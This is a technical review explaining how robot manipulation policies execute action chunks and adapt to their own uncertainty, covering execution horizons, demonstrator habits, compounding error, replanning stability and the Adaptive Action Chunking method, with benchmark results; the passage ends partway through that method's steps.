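# How robot policies act on their own uncertainty: shorter action chunks, sample selection and slower motion

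## How a robot policy plans and executes actions in chunks

A robot policy is a function that takes sensor readings and returns motor commands. In current research on robot arms, it is usually a neural network that learns from demonstrations. An operator steers the arms through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar commands from similar images. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) taught a two-armed robot to slot a battery into a remote control with only 50 demonstrations. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that also take a written instruction, use far more data. *π0* (2024) describes one that learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings across many robots.

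Most of these policies predict a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. Each action is the command for one tick of the controller, such as a target angle for each joint. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term from psychology and used chunks to reduce compounding error. A small mistake leaves the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors grow. A policy that predicts 100 actions at a time has one hundredth as many chances to make such mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated tests, the success rate was 1% with single actions and 44% with chunks of 100.

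The drawback of chunking is that the robot acts on old information while it executes a chunk. If a cup slides or the grasp slips, the remaining commands don't change. Several methods published since 2024 try to reduce this problem by measuring how uncertain the policy is and adjusting execution to match. Instead of stopping to ask for help, the robot executes less of the chunk, predicts again sooner, chooses a different candidate chunk or moves more slowly. Researchers still disagree about whether these changes help robots complete tasks or only delay failure, and the answer depends a good deal on where the uncertainty comes from.

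### One control cycle

The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk, and the execution horizon h is the number of those actions the robot carries out before the policy observes and predicts again. Papers use different letters for these two quantities, including k, L, s and T with a subscript.

π0 serves as an example, with H = 50. At the start of a cycle the policy receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The software then draws a block of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each of 18 action dimensions at each of the 50 future steps, which makes 900 numbers that mean nothing as motion. The network takes this block together with the observation and returns a velocity, a direction in which to shift every number. The software moves the block a tenth of the way and asks the network for a new velocity, ten times over. With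 A for the block, o for the observation, v for the network's output and τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished chunk), each step is

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o).

The resulting chunk resembles what an operator might have done. The network learns its velocities through flow matching. In training, the software blends a demonstrated chunk with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise back to the demonstration. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought diffusion to robot control. Diffusion works similarly, except that the network estimates the noise in the chunk, and the software removes some of it, adds a little fresh noise and repeats (100 times in the paper's simulated tests). People call both procedures denoising.

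The robot then executes the first h actions. The software discards the other H − h, and the policy replans from a new camera observation and new random numbers. During the h steps, the policy runs open loop, so new images do not change the planned sequence unless something interrupts it. Low-level controllers still correct the motors, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

A chunk of 50 actions at 20 actions per second lasts 2.5 seconds, and a robot that executes all of it goes 2.5 seconds without using a new image. If it executes only 10 actions from each chunk (h = 10), the gap shrinks to half a second and the policy runs five times as often. Published settings vary widely. *RoboQuest* (2026) uses chunks of 20 actions at 20 per second, or one second of motion. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) predicts 10 actions and executes 5, and *Real-Time Execution of Action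 Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports that executing about half the chunk is common practice. Accounts of π0 conflict. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its execution horizon as 16 or 25 of the 50 actions, depending on the robot, while *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the policies that execute the whole chunk.

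Running the policy also takes time. In synchronous execution, the robot waits for the computation, so the arm stalls between chunks. Asynchronous execution keeps the arm moving by computing the next chunk during the current one, but the new chunk is then based on an image taken before the old one ended. *FutureRTC* (2026) attributes jumps between consecutive chunks to this mismatch. *Physical AI* gives an example in which computation takes 100 milliseconds and the robot executes one action every 20 milliseconds. The image is 100 milliseconds old at the first action of a chunk and 280 milliseconds old by the tenth, though the robot receives 50 commands a second throughout.

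These delays limit all the methods described below. Liang and colleagues timed one call of GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, at 83 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Drawing 20 chunks in parallel took 106 milliseconds. Extra samples therefore add little delay on such hardware, at least when the processor can handle them together, but extra calls add much more. At 20 actions per second and h = 10, a synchronous robot would stop for 83 milliseconds after every 500 milliseconds of motion. At h = 2, it would stop for 83 milliseconds after every 100.

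### Two fixed schedules

The adaptive methods grew out of two schedules that treat every moment of a task alike.

Zhao and colleagues' policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), can use temporal ensembling. It predicts a new chunk at every step, so with chunks of 100 the robot soon has up to 100 predictions for the current moment, made between 0 and 99 steps ago, and executes their weighted average. Prediction i has weight exp(−m·i), where i = 0 is the oldest, so older predictions count for more. A smaller m evens out the weights and incorporates new observations faster. With m = 0.01, the newest of 100 predictions would weigh 0.37 times as much as the oldest. The averaging smooths the motion and raised ACT's success rate by 3.3%. It lowered the score of a comparison method that copies actions directly from the stored demonstrations, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that averaging mainly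 reduces a network's modelling errors, which copied actions do not have. Predicting a chunk at every step also requires a fast network. ACT takes about 10 milliseconds per call, so it can keep up with 50 steps a second. A seven-billion-parameter VLA cannot keep up if it takes 321 milliseconds per call, the best figure that *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* cites for the model OpenVLA.

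Diffusion Policy follows a receding-horizon schedule, in which it predicts 16 actions, executes 8, discards the rest and predicts again. Its real robots run at 10 actions per second, so the policy usually takes a new observation every 0.8 seconds. Chi and colleagues chose to execute 8 actions because that gave the best balance between steady motion and quick reaction on most of their tasks.

Most VLAs have inherited some version of this second schedule with a constant h. *PACE* (2026) objects that the constant applies "whether the predicted chunk describes a smooth transit or a contact event". The robot executes the same number of steps between observations when it carries a bowl through empty air as when it closes the gripper on the bowl's rim. An adaptive method has to beat a fixed h, and a fair comparison uses the best fixed h for the task because the policy's default may be a poor choice.

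### Why one observation yields different chunks

A generative policy given the same images twice will usually return two different chunks, because each call starts from different random noise. In a flow-matching policy such as π0, this starting noise is the only source of variation. The original kind of diffusion policy also adds noise during denoising. Chi and colleagues describe the starting noise as selecting a region toward which the chunk settles, and the later noise as able to push it into a neighbouring region. ACT also learns a distribution over ways of acting, but Zhao and colleagues set the variable that selects among them to zero at run time. Two calls on the same input then give the same chunk, so methods that compare samples don't work on ACT run this way.

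For policies that sample action chunks, the most common measure of uncertainty is how much the samples differ. A method might draw 20 chunks and compare them at each future step, for example by computing action entropy. But samples can differ for at least three unrelated reasons.

One reason a policy's samples can differ is that the task has several good solutions, called modes. In Push-T, a test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the arm can go around the block on the left or on the right, and Diffusion Policy approaches from either side about equally often. Modes come from the people who demonstrate the task. Liu and colleagues point to their unrecorded subgoals and preferences, including whether they are left- or right-handed. In Push-T, the samples split into two tight groups, and the robot can succeed by following either one, but it may fail if it switches between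 them when it replans.

Samples may also scatter because the scene is unfamiliar. Training shapes the network's output only around the situations in the demonstrations. Under distribution shift, for example when an object is somewhere it never was in the demonstrations, the network has not learned to turn different random starts into the same sensible motion. Adaptive methods are mostly meant to detect this kind of uncertainty, but the scatter is far from guaranteed.

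The last is noise in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues observe that even one person never performs a task identically twice. When their operator passed a piece of tape from one gripper to the other in mid-air, the handover happened in a different place each time because nothing marked the spot. People also vary more where precision matters less. A policy that learns this variation faithfully will produce spread-out samples in places where almost any of them would work. The variation also makes learning harder. On a simulated task of passing a cube between two arms, ACT succeeded 86% of the time when trained on scripted demonstrations and 50% of the time when trained on human ones.

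The main difficulty with reading spread as a warning is that these causes call for different responses, and a single number for disagreement does not distinguish them. When there are two good routes, the robot should pick one and stay with it. In an unfamiliar scene, a new image may help if the arm has since moved somewhere better covered by the data, but otherwise does little. Demonstration noise often needs no response. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these cases. Its method converts eight sampled chunks into paths through space, groups similar paths, and measures agreement only within the dominant group, so that two coherent routes do not register as instability.

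The opposite error, in which a policy is confidently wrong, is harder to deal with. If every demonstration had the mug in the same corner of the table and someone moves it, all 20 samples may reach for the old corner. The spread is then close to zero, and a method that uses only the spread will let the robot execute a long chunk. Chen and colleagues write that their agreement score is not "a calibrated estimate of correctness". Samples from one network share its systematic errors, so drawing more of them does not help.

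### Four adjustments, and no alarm

A method can use a signal of uncertainty to change execution in four ways. It can execute less of the chunk, choosing h when the chunk is predicted. It can stop partway if an observation during execution suggests that the rest of the chunk no longer fits. It can draw several chunks and choose one to execute. Or it can carry out the same motion more slowly.

A failure alarm uses similar signals to detect that an episode is going wrong, and then the robot halts or a person takes over. False alarms take up somebody's attention, so the designer has to set the threshold carefully. With the four adjustments, a false signal leads only to an extra policy call or a few seconds' delay, so the method can act on weak evidence in every cycle. However, the adjustments don't alert anyone that the robot is uncertain. When the policy cannot do the task, the robot carries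 on until it breaks something or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of actions per attempt (600 in Liang and colleagues' trials on a real arm). Turning a collision into a timeout may still be worthwhile on a real robot, but it only delays the failure and does not count as a success.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and four benchmarks recur:

- LIBERO has four suites of ten table-top tasks, which test spatial relations, different objects, different goals and long multi-part tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task.
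- LIBERO-Pro alters LIBERO's scenes to see whether a policy copes with change. Liang and colleagues use the part that shifts the objects' positions by increasing amounts.
- RoboCasa Kitchen has 24 tasks in simulated kitchens: moving objects, opening and closing doors and drawers, turning knobs and taps, pressing buttons.
- RoboTwin 2.0 has tasks for two arms, with random changes to clutter, lighting and table height.

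The benchmarks leave very different amounts of room for improvement. With its default schedule, GR00T N1.5 scored 94.1% on LIBERO and 59.7% on RoboCasa Kitchen in Liang and colleagues' tests. π0.5, the successor to π0, scored 97.0% on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 scored 53.2% at the smallest of three position shifts and 9.5% at the largest, while GR00T N1.5 fell from 11.3% to zero. An adjustment can therefore add at most three to six points on LIBERO itself. Liang and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, so one point is 20 attempts out of 2,000.

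## When replanning sooner helps and when it hurts

Most adaptive methods make the robot replan sooner, assuming that a new camera image is a better basis for the next actions than an old one. However, robots that replan after every action usually do badly. If the assumption always held, an execution horizon of one action would be best, and computing time would be the only reason to use a longer one. In *ExRL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 separately for four tasks on a real arm, with chunks of 50 actions at 20 actions per second, and ran each policy at three constant horizons.

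| Task | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Plugging in a charger | 7 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Sorting parts (stages completed) | 0 of 125 | 69 of 125 | 46 of 125 |

The robot did best with h = 10 on every task, though for folding it beat h = 50 by only one trial. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the relation between success and h the success-horizon curve. The curve is usually an upside-down U, and the paper reports that choosing the best h can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points.

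Success falls at long horizons because contact never goes exactly as the network predicted, and a robot in the middle of a long chunk can't correct for the difference. This happens even when nothing moves unless the robot pushes it, as in all of Zeng and colleagues' simulated tasks. It is harder to explain why success first rises as the horizon gets longer. Most simulations pause while the network computes, so replanning after every action adds no delay and gives the policy the most recent information possible. Yet the policy fails more often with a horizon of one action than with a horizon of six or eight.

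### Demonstrators with a memory

Zeng and colleagues trace most of the rising side to the people who record the demonstrations. A demonstrator is memoryless, or Markovian, if each action depends only on the present state of the scene, so that

p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) = p(a_t | o_t).

Human operators pause to check a grasp, or try an alignment twice before committing. Most policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, which don't show how long the arm has been waiting or how many attempts it has made.

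Suppose every operator holds the gripper still for nine steps after touching a handle and pulls on the tenth. The training data then contain ten almost identical images, nine paired with a command to wait and one with a command to pull. A policy that replans at every step can't tell how many steps it has waited, so it learns to pull with probability 0.1 at each step. About one time in three it pulls within the first four steps, perhaps before the fingers have closed, and about one time in eight it is still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that predicts a chunk while the gripper is still approaching can reproduce the whole pause and the pull after it, provided h is long enough to cover both.

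Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found such a pause in a LIBERO task, opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The operators stop for several steps once the gripper reaches the handle, around step 80 in the plotted episode. A policy that used only the current image predicted the operator's actions about as well as one that used older images, except around step 80, where its error jumped. When it controlled the robot, it departed from the demonstrated behaviour at the same point and reached positions that the training data did not cover.

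To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues changed only the demonstrator. They trained diffusion policies with two frames of context and H = 15, and ran them at horizons from 1 to 15 on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, Push-T, meshing a gear with others, and doing four chores in a kitchen. For the table leg, they compared demonstrations from three sources. The first was a human operator. The second was a program that decides what to do from the current and previous state, so it is effectively memoryless here because it uses no more history than a two-frame policy. The third was the same program with some human habits added, namely hidden random offsets to its waypoints, delays of up to 16 steps before moving to the next phase, and up to three rounds of back-and-forth alignment before picking up or inserting the leg.

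The policy trained on the human's demonstrations showed the upside-down U. With the memoryless program as teacher, success fell almost steadily as h grew, and replanning at every step was best. The upside-down U returned when the program had the human habits. On the other three tasks, Zeng and colleagues compared only human and memoryless demonstrators, and again found an upside-down U for the human data and a best horizon of 1 for the memoryless data. In the kitchen, they also had to give the policy a label for the order of the chores, which the images don't show. The failures at short horizons also fit the explanation. The robot hovered over the table leg and repeated reasonable alignment movements until time ran out. On Push-T, it wavered between two routes around the block.

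If frequent replanning hurts because the policy lacks history, a policy with more history should cope with it. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task with between 2 and 20 frames of context. The best horizon was 6 with two frames and fell to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames. The gain in peak success is modest. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, policies with 12 to 20 frames and a horizon below 4 reached 93.2%, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which needed a horizon of 6. With only 200 such demonstrations, the long-context policies still did worse at horizons below 4.

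They also tried two delicate tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per setting. One was to tip a single pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper.

| Task | Frames of context | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
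| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With 20 trials the uncertainty is large (the 50% could be anything from 30% to 70%), but the direction reverses in both tasks. With 12 frames, success at h = 2 fell back to 75% on each task. Zeng and colleagues think that once the frames cover the demonstrator's habits, adding more only makes the policy harder to train.

One criticism of methods that vary the horizon h during a task is that they don't fix the cause of the failure. They can choose a long horizon where a short one would fail, or a short one where a long one would fail. But a policy with two frames of context that replans in the middle of an operator's pause still receives the same ambiguous image, whatever signal prompted the replan.

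### Old images and implicit ensembles

When a robot executes a chunk, it commits to a sequence of actions and also acts on old images. Lazzati and colleagues separated these effects with delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step but from an image d steps old. They built one from an ordinary chunked policy with H = 20 by taking, at each step, action d + 1 of the chunk predicted d steps earlier. A delayed policy never commits to a sequence, so if it matches chunking, the benefit of chunking can't come from commitment.

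On held-out demonstrations from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the policy predicted the operator's action most accurately from an image ten steps (half a second) old. If the operators had been memoryless, the current image would have contained at least as much information about the action as any older one.

The success rates below, in percent, are for the best delay or chunk length in each case. Robomimic is a benchmark of simulated arm tasks. In Square, the robot fits a nut onto a peg. In Transport, two arms pass an object between bins. In Tool Hang, the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it.

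| Tasks | New action from current image | Chunked | One fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better. On Robomimic it does worse, by more than 20 points on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call implicit ensembling. Training on chunks of 20 teaches one network to predict the same action from the current image, from the image one step earlier, and so on back to 19 steps. The network therefore contains 20 predictors, each with its own errors. A robot that plays out chunks uses many of them in turn, while one with a fixed delay uses only one. To check this, they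 drew a new delay at random at every step, so the robot used all the predictors without playing out a chunk. This method came within a few points of chunking or beat it on every benchmark. Averaging the predictors instead of drawing among them worked less well on Tool Hang (42.2%).

If ensembling helps, an ensemble of separately trained networks should help more. Training several networks on the same data from different random initializations and combining their chunks raised the success rate from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. A separate test used a real Franka arm at 15 actions per second on three pick-and-place tasks, with 50 runs for each policy. Acting on the newest image alone did poorly, a fixed delay of five steps did better, and random delays matched or beat chunks of ten actions.

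With a horizon of h = 10, the robot acts on images that are 0 to 9 steps old, 4.5 on average (not counting computing time). With h = 2 the average is half a step. Cutting h therefore makes the robot act on newer images, from which the network predicts human actions less well. It also leaves the robot with fewer of the 20 predictors. Lazzati and colleagues point out a limit to their results. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies did not match chunking, and performance recovered only when they treated groups of five actions as one. They suspect that people correct their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so the actions between two corrections belong together.

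The two groups disagree on the remedy. Lazzati and colleagues write that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly, because each extra frame multiplies the situations the training data must cover. Zeng and colleagues got good results from such policies. The amount of data probably explains most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task on LIBERO, while Zeng and colleagues had 200 to 1,000 in most of their tests and found that long-context policies struggled at the lower end.

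### How much compounding error matters

Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks to limit compounding error, and some theory supports this reasoning. Lazzati and colleagues consider a policy that makes a small error ε at each prediction during an episode of T steps in a smooth, deterministic world. They construct a case in which a policy that predicts one action at a time from the current image loses performance in proportion to 2^T · ε. If the policy executes h actions per chunk, and predicts whole chunks accurately, the loss is at most proportional to (h + 1)^(T/h) · ε. In a 20-step episode, the factor multiplying ε is about a million for single steps and at most 121 for chunks of 10 actions. These are worst cases, and the gap is much smaller for robots that receive absolute target positions, where the loss grows with T² for single steps and T²/h for chunks.

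The same bound holds for a delayed policy, which replans at every step but acts on an old image. The old image provides the protection because the robot had drifted less when the camera took it. The protection doesn't require making fewer decisions, which is the usual explanation.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on the table-leg task in two ways. First they varied the number of demonstrations, because a larger dataset covers more of the positions into which a policy drifts. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best horizon was 4, so compounding error alone was enough to make chunks worthwhile. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the results shifted only slightly further toward short horizons. Second, they trained the policies to recover from mistakes. For each horizon they recorded the policy's failures, marked by hand when someone should have stepped in, collected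 a correction from that point and trained on it, in three rounds of 40 corrections. This fixed missed insertions and bad screwing. The best horizon became slightly shorter for the policy with the memoryless teacher but didn't change for the other policy, which kept hovering over the leg. The corrections came from the same demonstrator with the same habits, so they were unlikely to teach it to stop.

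Some evidence suggests that chunking can help for reasons other than history-dependent demonstrations. Across the LIBERO-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how history-dependent the demonstrations were and how much chunking helped. On several tasks, the single-step policy predicted the operators' actions as well as any delayed policy but failed much more often once it controlled the robot. Zeng and colleagues also mention an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Tool Hang, in which long horizons helped even though the demonstrator was memoryless and the policy could observe everything. They suspect too little training data, or the fact that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Discarding the failed episodes may have left demonstrations that no memoryless rule would produce.

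The dominant cause seems to depend on the size of the dataset. Compounding error matters a great deal with 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, but the demonstrator's habits matter more with several hundred. LIBERO, on which most adaptive methods report results, is one of the small datasets. It's less clear how to classify a VLA that was trained on thousands of hours of other tasks before being fine-tuned on LIBERO.

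### What a replan does to an error

Neither explanation covers what happens to an error after it occurs. Suppose the gripper is slightly off and the error grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, so that without replanning it would be 4.6 times as large after 16 steps. If each replan halves the error, a robot that replans every 8 steps has replanned twice by then and is left with 4.6 × 0.25 = 1.15 times the original error, while one that replans every 16 steps is left with 2.3 times. If each replan instead multiplies the error by 1.3, because the policy responds badly to a position absent from its training data, the figures are 7.8 and 6.0, and the robot that replans more often has the larger error.

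If the error grows by a factor g per step and is multiplied by c at each replan, then replanning every h steps makes the error after N steps g^N · c^(N/h) times the original. Since g^N is the same for every schedule, a shorter horizon reduces the error when c is below 1 and increases it when c is above 1, whatever the value of g. The growth does affect how short the horizon must be for the error to shrink from one replan to the next. This requires c · g^h to be below 1, which for g = 1.1 and c = 0.5 means replanning at least every seven actions.

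Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, calls the behaviour of an error during a chunk open-loop stability and its behaviour under replanning closed-loop stability. An error can shrink, grow or do neither clearly in each, which gives nine combinations:

| During the chunk, the error… | Replanning shrinks it | Replanning has no clear effect | Replanning makes it grow |
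|---|---|---|---|
| shrinks | little reason to shorten | no clear preference | longer chunks may avoid the growth |
| does neither clearly | shorter chunks may help | nothing to go on | a reason against shortening |
| grows | the clearest case for shortening | shortening stops the growth but doesn't correct the error | shortening alone solves nothing |

Goyal warns that these entries concern only the spread of errors and don't determine the best chunk length, because success also depends on how good the actions are.

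To fill in the table, Goyal took measurements at individual moments of a task. At each one, the simulator adds a small random error to the first action, about as large as the trained policy's typical mistake, and continues the episode. For the open-loop measurement, it replays the remaining actions unchanged. For the closed-loop measurement, the policy replans at every step, and a second run without the error uses the same random numbers, so the two runs differ only because of the error. Goyal then fits a growth rate to the distance between the runs over 24 steps and averages it over eight random errors. A state counts as stable if the distance at least halves over those steps at the fitted rate, and as unstable if it at least doubles, provided the rate also stands out from the noise. Of the twelve tasks measured, six have their own diffusion policy, four kitchen tasks use GR00T N1.5, and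 two have no trained policy. For those two, Goyal made only the open-loop measurement, on states from the demonstrations.

Errors rarely shrank on their own. Depending on the task and on where the states came from, 0% to 5.5% of states were stable during a chunk, 3% to 31% were unstable, and the rest were in between. Precise tasks had higher rates, with a median on Tool Hang almost three times that on a simple task of moving a can. Even with replanning, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, while hundreds were not. The clearest case for a shorter horizon is a state in which an error grows during the chunk but shrinks under replanning, and there were almost none of these. Far more often, replanning stopped the growth without reversing it, or the error grew either way.

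Goyal concludes that frequent replanning can be worse than playing out a chunk, but the labels support a weaker claim. Replanning at every step still helps if it only cancels an error's growth. Cancelling a growth of 1.1 multiplies the error by about 0.9, which still favours short horizons in the formula above. The measurements do show that a fresh image doesn't reliably bring the robot back on course. The policies learned only from successful demonstrations, and Goyal suggests that they would need training on disturbed states to learn recovery. The study also looks at one small position error at a time and doesn't connect the labels to success.

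The result depends heavily on how many steps the fit covers. When the same cube-lifting runs were fitted over 8 steps instead of 24, the unstable share rose from 21% to 70%. Errors grow quickly in the first few steps and then level off. For the diffusion policies' own chunks, the median error growth over 8 steps is a factor of about 1.05 to 1.12 per step, so the 1.1 in the example is realistic at the start of a chunk. Over 24 steps, the medians on all tasks lie between 1.006 and 1.026, so the 4.6-fold growth is too pessimistic. Goyal infers that a very short chunk may end while its error is still growing quickly, and that a robot that always replans at that point may accumulate a series of such errors. The measurements of single errors can't confirm this.

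An adaptive method would need to determine which row and column of the table currently apply. Goyal trained a network to predict this from camera images and joint positions. For growth during a chunk, it separated unstable from stable states with a score between 0.63 and 0.94 on demonstrations and policy runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For growth under replanning, the score exceeded 0.7 in only half the cases, and the estimate rests on very few stable examples. Recognising a dangerous moment seems easier than predicting whether replanning will help. Entropy and similar signals measure how certain the policy is about its own output, not either kind of growth.

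### Repeated restarts

Replanning also restarts the robot at the first action of a new chunk. If the new image is almost the same as the last one, the new chunk begins almost the same way. Suppose a policy has learned to start gently, with five actions of 1 mm each followed by fifteen of 10 mm. A robot that executes all 20 actions moves 155 mm. If it replans every five actions and the image barely changes, it repeats the gentle start each time and moves only 20 mm in 20 actions.

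Luo and colleagues call the cause "feature aliasing". Successive situations produce nearly the same internal features in the network, so it returns nearly the same first action. In one example, they ran an ACT policy on the Square task from a single state, once playing out the chunk and once replanning at every step. With replanning, the arm moved 19.4 mm during the interval they examined, yet its successive commands changed only 3.6% as much as the commands along the original chunk. The policy kept issuing the start of the movement and never ran the later part of the chunk, which contained the progress.

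To check whether this was more than an anecdote, they followed 72 states over 32 actions each, with diffusion and ACT policies on three Robomimic tasks. The first action tended to change less when the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.37 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.49). This moderate association doesn't show how often restarts cause failures. Replanning at every step led to success in one of three states that they picked because the first action kept repeating.

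Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, found the same behaviour on a real conveyor belt. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 60 demonstrations of picking a red cube off the belt, and compared the policy after 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. The 1,000-step policy did best with a horizon of h = 5 (71.1%), and the 5,000-step policy with h = 15 (66.7%). The 5,000-step policy hardly moves during the first actions of each chunk, so a robot that replans early keeps repeating the slow start and never picks up speed. The best scores differ by only two successes in 45 trials, but the best horizons differ by a factor of three on the same task and data, so a horizon tuned on one version of a policy may be wrong for the next.

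An uncertainty signal doesn't prevent this repetition. The sampled chunks may all have the same gentle start, and any method that cuts the chunk short for some other reason will still cause it.

### The price of a policy call

Benchmarks that count actions instead of seconds miss part of the time that short horizons add. Luo and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a small network, by trial and error on the real arm, to choose h. Early in training, the network often chose short horizons, which made episodes slow. The reward for plugging in the charger subtracted one point per action but nothing for the pauses while π0.5 computed. In later experiments, they penalized elapsed time instead.

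Computing during motion removes the pauses, but frequent calls can still slow the robot. On the conveyor belt, Li and colleagues ran the policy with 5,000 steps asynchronously. In successful trials, it made 12 calls and took 8.6 seconds at h = 15, and made 61 calls and took 15.1 seconds at h = 5. The first action of a new chunk took about 0.14 seconds to arrive in both cases, so the slower trials reflect hesitant motion more than waiting, which is consistent with the slow starts.

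Pauses can cause problems besides lost time. Lazzati and colleagues observed that a real arm moves slightly even when it receives no commands, so its state at the end of a computation differs from the one in the image. The demonstrations also contain no such pauses. They therefore began computing each action before the previous one had finished, which added one step of delay to every policy they compared.

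### Moving objects

Short horizons should help most when objects move by themselves. Li and colleagues' belt ran at up to 5 cm per second. At that speed, a cube travels 3.75 cm while the robot executes 15 actions from one image at 20 actions per second, and another 0.7 cm during the 0.14-second computing delay. At h = 5, the cube travels about 2 cm, including the delay.

They tested π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects, DOM and DOMINO, and on the belt, a rolling can and a cup that an operator pulled along on a rope. The best prediction horizon was 25 actions on DOM, which runs at 25 actions per second, and 30 on DOMINO, which runs at 30, so both equal one second of motion. With longer chunks, the robot carries out a plan for an object that has since moved.

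Short execution horizons helped mainly when the robot kept moving during the computation. On the belt at h = 10, synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials and asynchronous ones in 60% to 75%. A synchronous robot stands still during every call while the cube keeps moving. Li and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 with extra input about how objects had been moving. In synchronous mode it failed at short horizons, like the plain policy, but in asynchronous mode it succeeded in 60% to 70% of trials at every horizon.

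On the belt task, joining chunks smoothly mattered more than producing new actions quickly. On a separate static task, FASTER had its first new action ready in about 0.1 seconds, while real-time chunking, which steers the start of each new chunk toward the remainder of the old one, took about 0.33 seconds. Yet the two performed about equally well on the belt task. The best method, ABPolicy, fits one smooth curve through the recent and new actions. When a new chunk starts far from where the old one ended, the arm has to jump, and a short horizon makes such joins more frequent.

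On the fast belt, playing 30 actions per second instead of 20 raised ABPolicy's success rate from 13% to 93% and FASTER's from 0% to 33%, in 15 trials each. The robot finishes the same chunk in two thirds of the time, so the cube moves less before the chunk ends. A robot that slows down when it is uncertain would presumably do worse on this task, because the cube would move farther during each chunk.

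Li and colleagues also tested the adaptive method of Liang and colleagues, which draws 20 chunks at each call and executes less when they disagree. It never beat the best fixed horizon on the belt, and it failed on the stationary and the fast belt. Drawing the samples increased the wait for the first new action from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. They also think entropy is the wrong signal for this task, because a new image doesn't change the decision when the samples disagree, and the samples can agree even when the cube is about to slide out of reach.

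The evidence is thin because it comes from 45 trials of one policy on one task, using Li and colleagues' own implementation of the method. The delay and the moving cube also can't explain the failure on a stationary belt. Li and colleagues ran the comparison with the policy that had the slow start, and any early replan sends that policy back to the beginning of the movement, regardless of what the samples disagreed about.

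## Shortening the chunk when sampled actions disagree

A fresh image helps at some moments of a task and hurts at others, so a method that replans early must choose when to do so. One way is to sample many chunks from the same image, execute the actions on which they agree, and replan just before they start to differ. Liang and colleagues used this idea in Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), published in 2026 at the computer-vision conference CVPR. AAC needs no extra training, and at least three other groups have since reimplemented it for their own tests. In *Adaptive Action Chunking Strategy from World Feedback in Mixed Traffic*, Kim, Park and Kwon apply the idea to driving with a method called UA2C, which executes only the part of a chunk that appears reliable based on sampled chunks. They report better driving than with single actions or fixed chunks.

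### From 20 chunks to one cut

In the basic case, an action is seven numbers. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. At each policy call, the network produces 20 chunks from the same observation.

1. For each future step i, it takes the 20 proposed shifts and computes their covariance matrix Σ, a 3 × 3 table of how widely the proposals spread along each axis and how the axes vary together. It treats the proposals as samples from a normal distribution and computes the entropy ½ log[(2πe)³ det Σ]. The determinant grows with the volume that the proposals fill, so scattered proposals give a high entropy.
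2. It does the same with the 20 proposed rotations.
3. For the gripper, it counts the share p of samples that close it and computes −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is zero when all 20 samples agree and 0.69 when they split evenly.
4. It adds the three entropies to get E(i), the action entropy of step i.
5. It computes the running mean M(h) = [E(1) + … + E(h)] / h for every possible execution horizon h.
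6. It picks the h at which the running mean would rise most if the robot executed one action more, which is the h with the largest M(h + 1) − M(h).
7. If this h is below a minimum length, the robot executes the minimum instead.

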